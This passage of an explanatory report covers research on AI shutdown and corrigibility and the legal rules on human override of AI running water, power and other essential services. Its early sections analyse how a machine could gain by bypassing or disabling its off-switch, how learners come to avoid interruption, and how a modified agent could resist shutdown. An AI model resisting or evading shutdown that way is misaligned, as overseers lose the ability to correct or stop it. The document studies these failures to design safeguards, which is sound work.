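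The machine in the game also has no goal except serving the person. Suppose instead that it gains 5 from acting, whatever the action does to the person. If the action has a 60% chance of helping the person, a rational person would allow it 60% of the time, so waiting is worth an average of 3 to the machine, while acting without waiting is worth 5. The machine would therefore bypass the switch, and it would have a motive for deliberate entrenchment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection to the off-switch game, noting that nobody has solved the problem of getting an AI system to pursue a person's interests.

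Even a machine that shares the person's goals may have less reason to accept being switched off if it can learn about those goals elsewhere. When the person errs 15% of the time, waiting is worth 3.9. If the machine could disable the switch, learn U perfectly from another source and then decide, it would get 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as one of the conditions on which deference depends, along with how well the machine's confidence matches the true odds.

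In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that asking would reveal the person's actual preferences. Both seem plausible for trained systems, since training may not produce the idealized reasoner that the proofs assume.

### Learners that do not learn to avoid the button

A machine that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions without any calculation about the person at the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay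 indoors, although its owner would prefer it to fetch boxes. Another robot might learn to disable its off button by the same process.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner **safely interruptible** if interruptions do not change what it learns to do in the long run, so that it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the learner's behaviour, so that the interruption does not count as part of the task.

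Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner rates each situation as if it will take the best available action next, even when a person forces a different one. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so a forced stop lowers the rating of whatever led up to it. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this by having Sarsa use the action the learner would have chosen itself.

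The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button must sometimes fail early in training. Under one schedule that meets this requirement, the button works 90% of the time in a situation the learner has been in 100 times, and 99% of the time after 10,000. Such failures are hard to accept in a robot that could injure someone on its first day. Designers can choose a schedule with fewer failures, but the robot would presumably learn more slowly.

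In the off-switch game, the machine learns from a press of the switch that its plan was bad. A safely interruptible learner doesn't infer this from being stopped, so once people release it, it may go back to what it was doing. This works in the warehouse, where the robot's goal was right and only the rain was a problem. If the goal itself is wrong, people have to correct it while the machine is stopped.

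Not all learning algorithms have this property. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, classes both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix them. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents learning at once.

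### Making deference a separate goal

If deference depends on the machine's estimate of U, a bad estimate can remove it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the machine five goals in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for the person.
2. Keep the switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In the example of mistaken confidence, this machine would still calculate that acting was better by 0.6, but it would wait, and the person would get the 3.9. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game the machine waits no matter how information is divided or how often the person errs. For learned goals and several rounds, Nayebi proves only an upper limit on the chance of failure.

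The car with a toddler on board and a machine with a hostile user would also wait. Nayebi shows that a machine can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, or do good on average without deferring. To prove that this design benefits people, he has to assume that a vigilant person is at the switch and stops the machine whenever they expect it to do harm. Under the ranking, the machine will no longer resist being switched off by the wrong person, so deciding who can reach the switch becomes more important.

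*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving a machine the main goal of being switched off. A weak system could not reach its own switch, so it would work on the task that people gave it. A system strong enough to break through its restrictions would turn itself off. Conitzer warns that the system might destroy a great deal in order to shut down, or first build other powerful AI systems to make sure that it stayed off.

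Researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever bring about its own shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets the goal of designing machines that neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting conditions that look harmless will often do one or the other, even to their own detriment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because people may want a machine to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. The ban still makes sense in everyday use, since a machine that kept asking people to switch it off would be of little use as a controller.

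None of these designs protects a machine whose goals an intruder has rewritten. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine for every modified agent whether it will ever resist shutdown, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible. A hospital or water company that suspected such an intrusion would need an independent override, because it could not rely on the machine to shut down when told to.

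## Rules on human override where AI runs essential services

A water company that lets an AI system run its plant can still largely decide for itself whether to install an independent override. The most detailed official advice is voluntary, and the European Union's binding rules on stopping such systems do not apply until December 2027. Montana's legislature considered requiring a shutdown capability in 2025 but required only a written policy.

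### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also signed it, but owners face no penalty for ignoring it.

The safest arrangement it describes keeps the AI system out of the plant's control network. The plant sends data out, preferably over a one-way link, and the AI system has no standing access back in. In one example, an AI system analyzes a generator's data to try to predict failures 30 days ahead, and people decide when to do maintenance. A wrong prediction might lead the company to replace equipment too early. An intruder who took over the AI system could give bad advice but could not access the generator's controls.

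The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, with data exported from the plant. Because these models can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Models have improved since then, so invented readings may become less of a concern. But language models usually have some built-in randomness, so the same input can produce different answers, and auditors have trouble tracing why a model gave a particular answer.

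To show with 95% confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers also need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. They might have to repeat the tests whenever they update the model.

Some owners will still let AI control equipment directly. The agencies advise them to limit this unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. A safety threshold or a reading from a second sensor can trigger a human check. Owners should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies also suggest staff learn to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses.

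### Keeping out intruders and engineers

This advice is consistent as long as the AI system only makes recommendations. Once it controls equipment, the security measures and the override measures conflict. A one-way link out of the plant cannot carry commands in, so the owner has to run the AI system inside the plant's network or open a path from outside.

An AI system inside the network is harder for intruders to reach, but also harder for an off-site engineer who may understand it best. She can watch its behaviour through the outgoing link but cannot stop it. If the owner allows an incoming connection so that she can intervene from home, anyone who steals her password can use it too. The agencies also want owners to update their models regularly, which requires either that connection or a visit to the site.

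Suppose a pumping station is 90 minutes from the nearest technician, and its AI system needs to be stopped twice a year. Without a remote override, the station runs under faulty control for three hours a year. Suppose also that an intruder could use the remote link to cause a two-day outage. The link would then do more harm than good if such break-ins happened more than once every 16 years. This comparison assumes that an hour of outage is as bad as an hour of faulty control, which may be far from true if the fault is a chlorine overdose.

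The owner could reduce the conflict by restricting which commands the link accepts. If it accepts only a command to return the station to ordinary automation, an intruder can switch off the AI system but cannot set a dose or open a valve. The link is then only as safe as the ordinary automation, and the owner has to keep that automation working even if nobody uses it for years.

Manual control is harder to keep ready. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could also collapse if governments or employers assume permanent automation is close. A company with a good manual procedure might then be unable to hire anyone who could follow it.

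### What the EU counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk. They include AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

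- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act does not ban fully automatic operation.

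Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt in a safe state. This requirement suits a machine that is harmless when it stops. A water supply may not be harmless when stopped, because a plant that halts safely can still leave a town without water. Article 14 does not require the company to be able to run the service without the AI system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that technical standards were not ready.

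Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if a supplier lawfully sold one unit in 2027, a private utility could install an identical one in 2032 without meeting the new duties. Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even if a redesign would make them easier to override. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a public water supplier and a private one could use the same model under different rules.

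The 2026 law also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules would normally exclude software that only reduces a water plant's electricity bill, but should cover software that sets the chlorine dose.

Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, makes the second case less clear. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A dosing controller is needed, so by this description the monitor would require a stop button and the controller might not. However, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The 2026 wording covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health, so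 the controller probably counts as a safety component.

### Is automated defence exempt?

Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Suppose a technician is repairing the dosing controller at a water plant, and security software mistakes the technician for an intruder and isolates the controller from the network. The software might endanger the town as much as a faulty controller would. If the exclusion applies, Article 14 does not require the software's supplier to give staff a way to stop it.

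Security software may have only seconds to contain an attack, and an intruder would look for its stop button first. These are good reasons to treat it differently, but Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so the software could isolate a computer at once and staff could reconnect it later. The supplier would have to protect the stop button from intruders, perhaps by making it work only from inside the plant.

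The exclusion also seems narrow. It covers only products that are solely for cybersecurity, so it leaves out one that defends the network and also adjusts equipment. Under the 2026 amendments, AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for security software. A supplier could answer that the high-risk list covers only systems *intended* as safety components, and that its product is intended to catch intruders.

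The oversight duties very likely don't cover software that only raises alerts. On the better reading of the articles, they should cover software that can cut off equipment on which lives depend, but suppliers can argue that they don't. The EU could settle the matter by applying Article 14 to any security software that can act on such equipment.

Human override will matter at more plants if automated defence spreads. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, used *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* to ask Congress and the US administration to support AI-enabled defences inside operational technology. The group says attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond.

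### How Montana dropped its shutdown rule

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212*, as introduced in January 2025, contained a short and fairly strong override rule. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, review a plan each year for running the facility without the AI system, and test that plan.

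Montana Legislature records show that the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown capability with a risk management policy. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as softening the rules. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. Nine months later, the tracker's heading still described the bill as requiring shutdowns.

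The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), now law, requires a company to write a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The company writes the policy after it has started using the system, when changes are likely to cost more. The Act sets no deadline for the policy, does not require anyone to test it and contains no penalty. A company can also comply with a plan prepared under federal requirements. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) puts the same duty in the state's code.

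The duty also covers fewer systems than it did in the draft. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. Like the EU's recital, the Act excludes cybersecurity tools, and it names antimalware and firewall technologies separately.

Another change could make a shutdown rule harder to bring back. The Act mainly protects a right to own and use computers, which Montana's government may restrict only for a compelling reason and by narrow means. The draft listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling reason, but the final Act lists only writing a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that its reason is compelling, which the draft had already established.

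A shutdown duty could have burdened small utilities, and a "reasonable" time is vague. Legislators could have dealt with both problems by setting different times for different services. The draft was stronger than Article 14 in one respect, because it required a tested way to keep the service running without AI. That requirement matters more because officials cannot count on stopping an AI system from outside. Colgan and colleagues found that US authorities could not legally cut power to such a system quickly.

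### Setting limits on autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen argue in a March 2026 paper that neither full automation nor a simple override is enough for critical infrastructure. They propose bounded autonomy, in which an AI system acts within limits and the amount of human involvement depends on the task.

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set constraints and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
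| Human on the loop | Watch the system and step in if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring a service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set the goals, the limits and the point at which people take over | Disasters, cyberwarfare and large failures |

The scheme improves on a general demand for human control, because nobody can approve a grid adjustment within milliseconds. But a large failure may start as a small fault during steady operation, and either the AI system or a person has to recognise that a different arrangement now applies. If the AI system makes that judgement and misreads the situation, it will stay in charge. If a person makes it, they have to take over after hours of watching, which Bainbridge found people do badly.

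Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and they recommend exercises and simulator training. They also note that AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. They base their argument on earlier research, law and technical standards and did not test the four arrangements, so their paper is not evidence that switching between them works in practice.

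ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 standards document they cite, covers the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. This protection does not depend on a well-timed switch. At a water plant, for example, a simple device could cap the speed of the chlorine pump whatever the AI system commands. The cap works in all four arrangements, even if no one spots the fault. Another document they cite, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers whether people can observe a system, take control from it in time and verify that they can do so.

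### Carnegie's case for acting now

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky urge US governments and companies to build resilience into infrastructure before AI becomes too expensive to remove or repair. They propose applying established methods for managing the risks of new technology in critical systems. They argue that the current investment boom can cover the cost, but that the opportunity will not last.

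The paper cites the internet as a precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks ever since. In the paper's view, the stakes are higher with AI, partly because it is expected to displace workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course.

They add that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. A grid operator might use AI in a distant data centre to restore power after a blackout. If the data centre or its communications links have also lost power, the operator may have to restart the grid without the AI. Backup generators would help for a while. An owner could find such circular dependencies by checking whether each fallback would still work if everything the AI system relies on had failed.

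There is a strong case for adopting cheap measures early if they will be useful however AI develops, such as a physical switch or a maintained manual valve. The case for early detailed rules is weaker because the technology changes every few months. The EU legislated early, then had to postpone the duties on high-risk systems because the standards explaining how to comply were late.

### Who takes the blame

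When an automated system fails, its operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators misled by the valve light at Three Mile Island.

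Putting a person in charge of an AI system can create a crumple zone, where that person takes the blame for the system's failures, even if the law intends the opposite. Suppose the system adjusts equipment at 20 pumping stations every five minutes and one employee has to approve each change. She has to make 240 decisions an hour, or one every 15 seconds. She will approve nearly all of them without reading them, and after an accident the record will show that she approved the change.

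Operators do sometimes deserve blame. Someone who ignores a clear alarm for an hour should answer for it, and a rule that always excused the operator would remove a reason to pay attention. Elish's idea is compatible with this, since it concerns blame out of proportion to control. Investigators can judge a particular case by first checking McDermid's conditions of time and independent information, and then asking whether the person had the power to stop the system.

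| Rule | Time | Information | Power | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Warns that problems can outrun operators, but sets no minimum | Other sensors, logs and explanations of the system's output | Bypass, replacement and fallback | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Ability to monitor the system and interpret its output | Override, reversal and a stop procedure, with authority to use them | Binding from December 2027, with exemptions |
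| Montana's draft | A reasonable time to return to human control | No specific duty | Ability to disable AI control, with a tested fallback | Never enacted |
| Montana's Act | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | Binding, but requires only a policy |

Once it applies, the AI Act will help the person named as overseer more than the other rules do. Its fines fall on the organisations that supply or use the system, though her employer could still dismiss her or a prosecutor could charge her. Some older rules are more specific about the powers people have. US nuclear rules let a senior licensed operator approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency, and NASA's standard requires crews to be able to override most flight software.

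None of the four AI rules in the table guarantees the overseer enough time to decide. Montana's draft came closest, but its "reasonable" time covered only the return to human control, not the minutes someone needs to work out that the AI system is wrong. A regulator could require suppliers to state how long a person has between the first sign of a fault and irreversible harm, and to automate the response if that is only a few seconds.

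The company could then plant faults in a simulator to test whether people can catch them in the time available. If trained overseers miss 15 out of 20, the company should redesign the job, and it would have little excuse for blaming an overseer who missed a real fault.
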